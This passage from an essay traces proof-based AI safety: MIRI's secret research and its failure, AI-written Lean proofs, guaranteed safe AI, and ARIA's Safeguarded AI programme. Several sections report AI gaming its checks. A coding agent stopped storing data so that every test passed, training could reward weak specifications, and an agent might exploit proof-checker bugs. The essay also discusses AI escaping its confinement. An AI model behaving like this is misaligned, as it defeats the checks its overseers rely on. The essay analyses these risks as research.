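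That background resembles formal methods, but the project was neither a plan to verify AI nor a return to symbolic AI. Soares had said in 2016 that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers. In 2018 MIRI said it wanted to make parts of thinking transparent "without being GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for symbolic AI). MIRI's closest work to formal methods was by Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer it hired to build a language for complex programs "with known desirable properties". MIRI said this work was independent of its new directions and not part of its core research.

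### What secrecy hides

Few people outside MIRI know what the project produced. From 2018, MIRI kept most new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons, including that writing for outsiders takes time and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publication. The main fear was that a better understanding of optimisation might help others build powerful AI sooner.

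Soares explained this fear with two examples. Interval arithmetic, which verifiers use to bound a network's output, makes calculations more trustworthy but doesn't speed anything up, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning. MIRI did not know which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

MIRI expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit, to get criticism from other scientists, and to show donors that the work deserved support. Soares still thought the policy would speed up research overall.

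In December 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, and it had moved too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares could not say whether it failed because MIRI had carried out the work badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and others began new experiments.

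Another team might succeed with the same ideas if MIRI's execution was at fault, but could spend years rediscovering the error if the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell which of the three causes was responsible without the code, the failed attempts or a description of the theory. By contrast, anyone can read the proofs behind Certigrad or run Reluplex and see the limits of each. MIRI's project is therefore weak evidence about whether an alternative to gradient descent is possible. It is no evidence about theorem proving or symbolic AI, because MIRI wasn't trying to use them.

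The policy also obscured possible successes. In 2018 Soares mentioned having come across a solution to the original tiling-agents problem while working on something else. He gave no details and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

### From research to policy

MIRI's spending rose steeply during the secret project and peaked in 2020. It fell by about 30% over the next two years and has since recovered most of the way. These are its own figures:

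| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Agent foundations, with some machine learning |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Agent foundations and new unpublished research |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Unpublished research, until its failure |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new plan |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million (expected) | Public communication and policy |
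| 2026 | About $8 million (projected) | Public communication and policy |

MIRI was still receiving money when the project failed. By December 2020, Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million for the year, more than two-thirds of the support it had received. MIRI's spending total for 2020 includes the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic.

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI gave up on technical research as its main purpose. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. Some of its staff had been surprised by how impressive recent language models were and by how seriously the public took warnings about extinction. In autumn 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median forecast of nine years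 until general AI, or about 2032.

MIRI's new strategy did not include the agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had come to doubt that its kind of work could yield significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to separate. MIRI praised the team's research and did not say that anyone had found it mistaken.

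Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that the decision process and the search for jobs and grants had taken up much of the year's research time. Demski had not yet found funding. Demski and two co-authors published a theorem on trust between agents in 2025, after MIRI had closed the programme it belonged to.

At the end of 2025, MIRI said that it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research in-house. It projects spending about $2.3 million on research in 2026, largely on governance questions such as how countries could verify an agreement to stop developing superintelligence. A further $3.2 million is for communication with the public and policymakers, and the rest is for running the organisation.

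### How far did proof-based work shrink?

Few published figures separate safety research by method, so any measure of the shift is rough. Proof-based projects won only 5% of the money in the 2015 grant competition, so their share of safety funding could not fall much. Agent foundations had more room to decline, since it was the subject of MIRI's first research agenda in 2014. Ten years later, MIRI no longer employed a team to work on it.

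MIRI's public writing in 2020 gives a picture of the years between. MIRI asked three of its researchers and associates for the highlights of their year, and they chose 15 of their own pieces:

- Evan Hubinger chose eight, all about ways to align machine-learning systems. The largest was an overview of 11 proposals for prosaic alignment.
- Demski chose four, on the theory of rational agents and how they might learn human standards.
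- Stuart Armstrong chose three, on how AI systems learn goals and concepts.

None of the 15 highlights was about a proof assistant or a verified program. The sample is tiny, and MIRI warned that its public work did not represent all of its work. Still, more than half of the highlights belonged to the approach that Christiano had defended against MIRI's scepticism four years earlier.

Proof-based research on AI has probably grown in absolute terms. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers began only in 2020, and specialists in robotics and control have continued to develop shields and provers. Most of that growth was in university departments and public programmes, outside the organisations that worry about advanced AI. Research on agents that decide by proof shrank because MIRI, which had done most of it, stopped.

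Newcomers' preferences probably contributed. MIRI admitted in 2018 that only an unusual kind of mathematician could work on its older agenda. Anyone trained in machine learning could start on a problem from the 2016 list. Dewey expected most of the value of safety grants to come from bringing more people with that training into the field, and thought MIRI's theory was poorly suited to that. But newcomers preferred machine learning largely because they expected it to matter and could run experiments with it, so their choices are hard to separate from the rise of deep learning.

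### The case that they gave up too soon

Defenders of mathematical safety research think researchers gave up on it too soon. They point out that forecasts about AI are uncertain, and that theorists may have decades if governments slow development or progress stalls. Experimental methods might also work for AI at about the human level but fail for systems far beyond it. In that case, the experiments would give people perhaps ten or twenty years to develop the deeper theory they would need. Someone at MIRI disagreed with its change of strategy for a different reason, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best and that regulators would need technical work on safety standards.

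The defenders add that many of today's experiments are about problems that theorists identified first. They argue that mathematical research costs little and that not all mathematicians can retrain as machine-learning engineers, so supporting them takes little away from other work. They also think this research is unlikely to speed up dangerous AI, but that is doubtful, because MIRI kept its results secret for years out of fear that they might.

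The defenders are right on the main point, which is that nobody refuted agent foundations and its sponsors dropped it because they thought time was running out. A longer deadline would weaken that reason considerably, but it would not answer Dewey's objection that axiomatic theories of reasoning had never helped anyone fix a real AI system. More time would help only if somebody used it to produce an example, and Dewey named attempts to do so as the most likely way to change that view.

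## How did deep learning change the cost of proofs?

Some machine-learning researchers started working on proofs while safety researchers were moving away from them to machine learning. By late 2026, language models could write machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures and of properties of widely used software. The labour that had made seL4 so expensive is no longer the main obstacle to verifying ordinary programs, but writing the right specification remains a major one.

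### A prover that may be wrong

A neural prover works in a loop with a proof assistant such as Lean:

1. The proof assistant displays what remains to be proved.
2. A neural network proposes the next step, or a whole proof.
3. The proof assistant checks the proposal. If it is invalid, the network receives an error message and tries again.
4. Developers add the accepted proofs to the training data, which makes the network more likely to propose similar steps in future.

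One example is a program that returns m, the larger of x and y. The network might first try to prove m ≥ y by simplifying the formula. Lean rejects this because m depends on which branch the program took. The network then proposes treating x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases. Lean replaces the goal with two easier ones, and a standard arithmetic procedure proves both.

The network doesn't have to be reliable, because a checker can reject its invalid proofs. Suppose only one attempt in a hundred produces a valid proof, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, whereas without a checker someone would have to find the few valid proofs among 500 that all look plausible. CompCert had used the same arrangement on a small scale to assign registers. Assuming independence is generous,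 though, since attempts at a hard theorem may all fail for the same reason.

The checker also makes training easier because a prover's reward can be exact, with 1 for a proof the kernel accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The network can therefore train on millions of theorems without human judges. By contrast, when Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, their reward model was an estimate of what people wanted. A prover's reward can be wrong only if the checking software has a bug or the theorem isn't the one its author meant.

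An early system, DeepMath (2016), was developed mostly at Google. It used neural networks to predict which known theorems would help prove a new one, and left the proof to a conventional prover. Geoffrey Irving, one of its developers, later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) was a language model that wrote the proof steps itself. It proved 56% of a test set from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, compared with about 21% for the best earlier system. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had learned from its own successful Lean proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A companion system solved a fourth, bringing their joint score to silver-medal level.

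### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

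Nobody had to. A joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day on four grounds: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and independent checkers accept the proof. Only the first of these required expert reading, and the statement is one line long. In Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it amounts to this:

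for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone proved it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

One checker accepted the whole proof in over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of some 76,000 lines, about 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version too. The length of an AI-written proof is therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

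Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Lacking a full explanation is a loss for mathematics, but a safety engineer who trusts the statement and the checker can accept that.

Costs are easier to estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents translated a known proof into Lean in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost about $150,000, roughly the cost of one researcher for a year. This estimate excludes the tokens the agents read and the salaries of the people who built the system.

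### From theorems to programs

Verifying software matters more to the original safety bet than proving results in number theory, and in 2025 models were still unreliable at it. That year Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program that met the specification and prove that it did. Existing models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver does much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The tasks were mostly small and self-contained. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that on longer projects Claude could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as "project manager". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, nevertheless expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

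By July 2026 an amateur could get useful proofs cheaply. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how a programmer wrote a decompressor in Lean. The decompressor builds a table of states, and fast decoding is safe only if the table has certain properties. For example, reading the prescribed number of bits in any state must lead to another valid state. Several models could prove four such properties automatically in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier.

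Much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. One of the researchers was Jason Gross, who took part in MIRI's 2016 workshop.

These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random data to a program and watch for crashes. According to a Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted each test into a specification that the code doesn't crash on any input up to 64 MB. Claude had to prove this about the compiled code. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. The method avoids the hardest part of verification, which is defining what a library is for, because it only requires that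 the library never crashes.

Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The properties include authentication and forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs on their own.

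In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used agents to copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copies. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems apply to the copies, and the evidence that the copies match CPython comes only from testing.

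| System | What the proofs establish | Lines | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The code never departs from a full specification | 200,000 | Kernel of 8,700 lines of C, except its start-up code |
| Open-source libraries (October 2026) | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | 180 million | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |
| Signal (November 2026) | Secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million | Machine code for the initial handshake and message encryption |
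| Python (November 2026) | Various properties of Lean copies | 613,318, including the copies | 16% of the program |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and that their guarantees hold within a model of the processor and of Linux.

The 20 person-years spent on seL4 come to about four working hours per line of C. At that rate, a 50-line function would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, whereas ImperialViolet's models needed 20 minutes for the table. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because much of the labour on seL4 went into invariants that hold across the whole kernel, and a function that builds one table has no comparable invariants. ImperialViolet warns that the effort may grow steeply in larger systems.

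The AI-written proofs are also longer. seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof per line of C. OpenNET has about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. The new proofs therefore use more text to establish a much weaker property. The extra length hardly matters if nobody has to read or maintain them. Changing under 5% of seL4's code once took a person-year of new proof work. If a model can redo such work in a day, verification becomes practical for software that changes every week. The large projects are only weeks old, so nobody has yet kept such proofs up to date for years.

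### Irving's forecast

In June 2026 Irving forecast that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified by 2027. Even if the deadline is the end of 2027, only about thirteen months remain.

Some of the progress on compilers has come from bypassing them and verifying machine code directly. The Signal and open-source projects did this because a proof about machine code holds whatever compiler produced it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on the most common kind of desktop and server processor. Verifying individual programs doesn't verify the compilers most programmers use, but it reduces the need to verify them.

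According to OpenNET, Claude has proved that the Linux kernel's code for one compression format matches the format's published standard. The whole kernel has roughly 40 million lines, and verifying it at seL4's rate would take about 92,000 person-years and 920 million lines of proof. AI can supply the labour, but the size of the proof would still be a problem. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that the current way of running independent checkers doesn't scale to a billion lines. Any one machine uses only a fraction of the kernel's code, which makes the task smaller.

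Linux also lacks a complete specification. Andrews and Zhang found the same problem with Python, whose manual leaves out many unusual cases, so in practice the language is defined by what its interpreter does. Proving by 2027 that Linux never corrupts its own memory looks ambitious but conceivable. The forecast is much less plausible if it means proving that Linux always does what it should, because somebody would first have to write down what that is.

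None of the projects described here verifies a chip. They assume a mathematical model of one.

If Irving turns out to be right, it would be much harder for an AI system to break out of the software that confines it. Such confinement was the first stage of Omohundro's 2015 plan. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that verified infrastructure would help against AI-assisted cyberattacks but would not solve AI safety in general.

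### A compressor that doesn't compress

The compression library zlib is a good example of how a proved program can still be the wrong one. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI converted zlib from C to Lean, passed its tests and proved a theorem that, in simplified form, is

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data.

This is the most important property of a compressor, because without it people lose their files. But the theorem also holds if compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, in which case a 10 MB file still takes up 10 MB.

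An engineer might add the requirement that the output is always shorter than the input, but no program can meet it. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and decompress could not recover both.

The engineer could instead require the output to follow the published zlib format, so that other programs can read it. This rules out the plain copy, but the format allows blocks of uncompressed data for material that can't be made smaller. A program that puts everything into such blocks follows the format and satisfies the round-trip theorem, yet makes every file slightly larger.

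Users want a program that makes typical files much smaller, but no formula defines "typical". The sensible solution is to prove that no data is lost and to measure the compression on a collection of real files. The AI that converted zlib started from a working compressor, so it had no need to cheat, but other agents have cheated. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test.

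### Specifications that nobody has read

It is tempting to let AI write the specification too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows what can go wrong. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles without complaint:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the mistake. A specification that is too weak, like the compressor's, is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the right one, and the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake. If the same model writes the statement and the proof, and its reward depends only on the checker, training could teach the model to prefer weak statements.

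Mismatches between proofs and claims are already common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume it.

Reading a theorem's statement can also take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line because experts had already written and checked the definitions it uses. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

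Software is usually closer to the second case. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, three times the length of seL4's C code. That is far less than 6.5 million lines of proof, but still a lot to review closely. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for a company that sells verification services, but Xena's examples support it.

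### Attacks on the checker

Making proofs easier to produce also puts more pressure on the trusted base. In August 2026, Lean's developers had to repair bugs in its kernel that could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but AI had become very good at finding such bugs.

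The developers responded by building a new proof checker that was itself verified. Under close supervision by Breitner, Claude wrote the checker, called con-leche, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this sort unavoidable, and Fallenstein and Kumar had needed a similar one for HOL in 2015. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

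Con-leche could still give wrong results if Lean's compiler mistranslated it. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug, so checking a proof with both checkers protects well against compiler errors.

Most verified programs don't have such a backup. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a programmer fed random data to a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it didn't cover the runtime.

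## Are today's programmes for guaranteed safe AI the old bet again?

In 2023 AI could not yet write proofs about large programs, but Tegmark and Omohundro, both from the early safety debate, based a plan on the expectation that it soon would. They argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that only machine-checked proof can guarantee that humans will stay in control of very capable AI. Omohundro had written nearly the same thing in 2015.

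A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea a name and a general form. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Russell, whose 2015 papers had made the case for proof; Seshia, who had explained why learning systems are hard to verify; and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. The form of the theorem has also hardly changed since 2015. The big differences are who writes the proof and which part of the system it covers.

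### Chips that refuse unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard, and one checker for the Metamath library is only 300 lines long.

They want to extend this to physical equipment. A "provable contract" is a rule built into secure hardware, which checks that an action complies before it happens. Suppose terrorists want an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make its DNA and drones to spread it. Under the plan, data centre chips would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesis machine would not make DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. All makers of powerful hardware would have to follow the same standards.

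In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the AI itself would mostly not be a neural network, a view they called controversial. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. This part of the plan has held up worst. Gross and colleagues could not fully explain even tiny one-layer transformers, and nobody has turned a leading language model into readable code.

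### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the AI. They put three components around it:

- The world model takes the present situation and an action that the AI proposes. It returns the outcomes that could follow.
- The safety specification takes an outcome and returns a verdict on whether it is acceptable. It can also set a limit on how probable a bad outcome may be.
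- The verifier takes the AI, or just its proposed action, along with the other two components. It returns a proof that the specification holds in the world model, or an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

In the theorem Russell and colleagues described, the world model would be a very detailed φ, the assumption about the environment, and the specification would be ψ, the requirement. The newer scheme mainly adds numerical measures of risk, so that a society could decide how much risk it accepts and ask developers to prove they stay below that level.

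A world model must handle two kinds of uncertainty. Some events, such as rain tomorrow, can be given a probability. For others, people know only the range of possibilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian. The model would list everything a person might do, and the proof would have to cover all of it. This avoids the need to predict what people will do, but if the list is long, few of the AI's actions will be proved safe.

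They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully checked | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete account of what humans might want in every context |
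| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | 4: a program that generates test inputs and adapts them to provoke failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Several older projects fit on these scales. A program that returns the larger of two numbers needs no world model, because 5 is larger than 3 in every world. Anthropic's constitution resembles level 2 of the specification scale, where a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. A sound proof about a neural network is at level 9 of the verifier scale even if it covers only tiny changes to one photograph, so a high level on one scale doesn't make a system safe.

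Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also allows estimates that approach the right answer with more computing time. Such an estimate may still be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to release a system.

Their examples vary just as much. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is that both versions behave identically and that the new one lacks certain security holes. An engineer could formalise that, at least for simple programs. The specification for a medical AI is that it diagnoses diseases precisely and recommends effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". Those phrases describe what a specification and a model would have to achieve.

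### Charging cars from one cable

An electricity network is a more promising case, because engineers already express its limits as numbers. Imagine a cable that can carry 1,000 kilowatts (kW) to a neighbourhood. Every half hour, an AI decides how fast to charge the residents' electric cars. With invented figures, the scheme works like this:

1. In the world model, the homes use between 500 and 800 kW, and nobody assigns probabilities within that range. The load on the cable is this figure plus the power for charging.
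2. The specification is that the load never exceeds 1,000 kW.
3. The AI proposes to charge at 250 kW. In the worst case the load is 800 + 250 = 1,050 kW, so the verifier rejects the proposal.
4. The AI tries 200 kW. The worst case is now exactly 1,000 kW, and the verifier issues a certificate.

The AI can be a network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the number 200. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields work the same way.

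But a controller that never charges a car also meets this specification, so the engineer adds a requirement that every car be full by morning. If 100 cars each need 30 kilowatt-hours, they need 3,000 in total, but ten hours at 200 kilowatts supplies only 2,000. No controller can guarantee both requirements in this world model. The engineer has to find tighter limits for night-time demand, accept a small chance of overload, or leave some cars partly charged.

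The certificate can also be correct on a night when the cable overloads. If a cold spell pushes household demand to 900 kW, the load reaches 1,100. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 17,520 half-hours. If ε is one in a million, the probability that the guarantee holds all year is at least 98.3%. If ε is one in 10,000, that minimum drops to 17%. The proof is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference in safety comes from how well someone measured household demand.

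A runtime monitor could detect the unexpected demand and reduce the charging. This works better for a cable than it did for the car on a wet road, because a cable takes time to overheat.

Real networks are harder because the controller affects what happens next. One remedy is a certificate function, which reduces the system's state to a single number. Suppose x is the difference between the grid's frequency and its target of 50 hertz, and a controller halves x every second. Let V(x) = x². After a second, V is x²/4, which is smaller whenever x isn't zero, so the frequency must approach the target. For a complicated controller, a neural network can search for a suitable V, and a verifier must then confirm that V falls from every possible starting point. A bad guess only wastes time, as with the heuristic in the CompCert compiler.

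### ARIA's £59 million

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned the framework into a £59 million programme, described in its *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The field was small. By ARIA's count, papers on formal methods in AI rose from about three in 2018 to 30 in 2023, when there were more than 1,000 on language models.

The original programme of 2024 had three areas:

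- Tools: languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates, software to store and check them, and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. The first call, for theory, offered £3.5 million, according to ARIA (2024).
- Machine learning: a single grant of £18 million, which ARIA planned to give to one organisation that would build AI able to use the tools.
- Applications: £5.4 million from ARIA for ten teams, with another £8.4 million planned for a second phase.

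The goal was a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's decisions through only if they come with a guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures combine. Alessandro Abate, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, leads a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Vanessa Kosoy received funding for a mathematical theory of learning agents, the project on the list closest to MIRI's old agenda. By September 2026 at least seven projects had closed, including Kosoy's, though they may simply have reached their planned end.

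The application teams began with groundwork. ARIA reports that one team, which studied pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project on equipment at the edges of the electricity grid. The team set out to create test problems and a software platform, then adapt the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper. The project's outputs include a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for the network's limits and for uncertainty. The method is useful to a grid operator, but it doesn't yet provide a certificate that the limits hold.

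The biggest change came in autumn 2025, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area close to the deadline for applications. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply most of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million, nearly a third of the whole budget, into the tools.

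In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new programme director, Nora Ammann, gave a second reason for changing course. An early international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

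The loss of hope for an agreement matters more to the original idea than the cancelled grant, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it and developers can choose not to use one. Verified software in a power station protects the station from any attacker, whoever built the attacker's AI. ARIA has therefore moved from restraining AI towards protecting other systems from it. It also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

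Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. He cited HACMS as evidence that such a firewall could work. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

In December 2026 ARIA was still accepting applications for cybersecurity projects. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group of attackers tests what they build. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one team's project, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that distributes users' questions to language models and returns the answers, so that customers who share a chip can't see each other's data. Even if Keystone succeeds completely, it would not stop a harmful answer from reaching the customer who asked the question.

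Other funders have made similar choices. The research organisation RAND conceived and funded an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, software in the Linux kernel that sets up encrypted connections. Galois is working on it with the company Math, Inc., and describes it in *High Voltage*. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It claims only that proofs can close off many of the routes an AI agent might exploit, and accepts that they can't remove every risk.

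### Can anyone prove something about the physical world?

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the best-known attack on the larger ambition. Dickson contrasts guaranteed safe AI with structural engineering, where models of the forces on a bridge produce estimates and tolerances. The new proposals promise formal guarantees about much messier systems, for which no adequate model exists.

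Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as an example, but for the opposite purpose. They write that about a quarter of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it supports Dickson at least as much, because engineers achieved the improvement with approximate models, generous safety margins and inspections, without proving that any bridge would stand.

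DNA synthesis shows where the two sides differ. A machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since it would only have to compare strings of letters. To refuse every harmful sequence, it would also need a model of what new DNA does inside a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The list is still useful, but a capable attacker would look for a harmful sequence that isn't on it.

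In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that people should design systems so that others can verify their safety. Programmers already do this. No program can determine whether every possible program will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a loop counting down from ten will. The answer works for chips, firewalls and DNA machines, because engineers design them, but not for the human body or the economy, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

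Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge of complexity by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a real advantage over testing, where the assumptions are easy to miss. But because the method still relies on assumptions, "guaranteed" overstates what it can deliver outside a computer.

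Their other reply is that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to consider everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge could also be spread across billions of weights, where no human expert could check it.

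Hardware poses a smaller version of the same problem. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of memory chips, in which repeated access to one row of cells can change the contents of the next. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware as well, from the sensors to the processor, and making it reveal any tampering. That would remove many attacks, but the proofs would still depend on a model of the chip.

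### Harm that nobody can define

Manipulation is harder to handle than voltage, because the missing piece is the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice and find problems with each way of writing the rule:

- The rule could forbid advice that leads to harm. The verifier would then need a model of the user's life.
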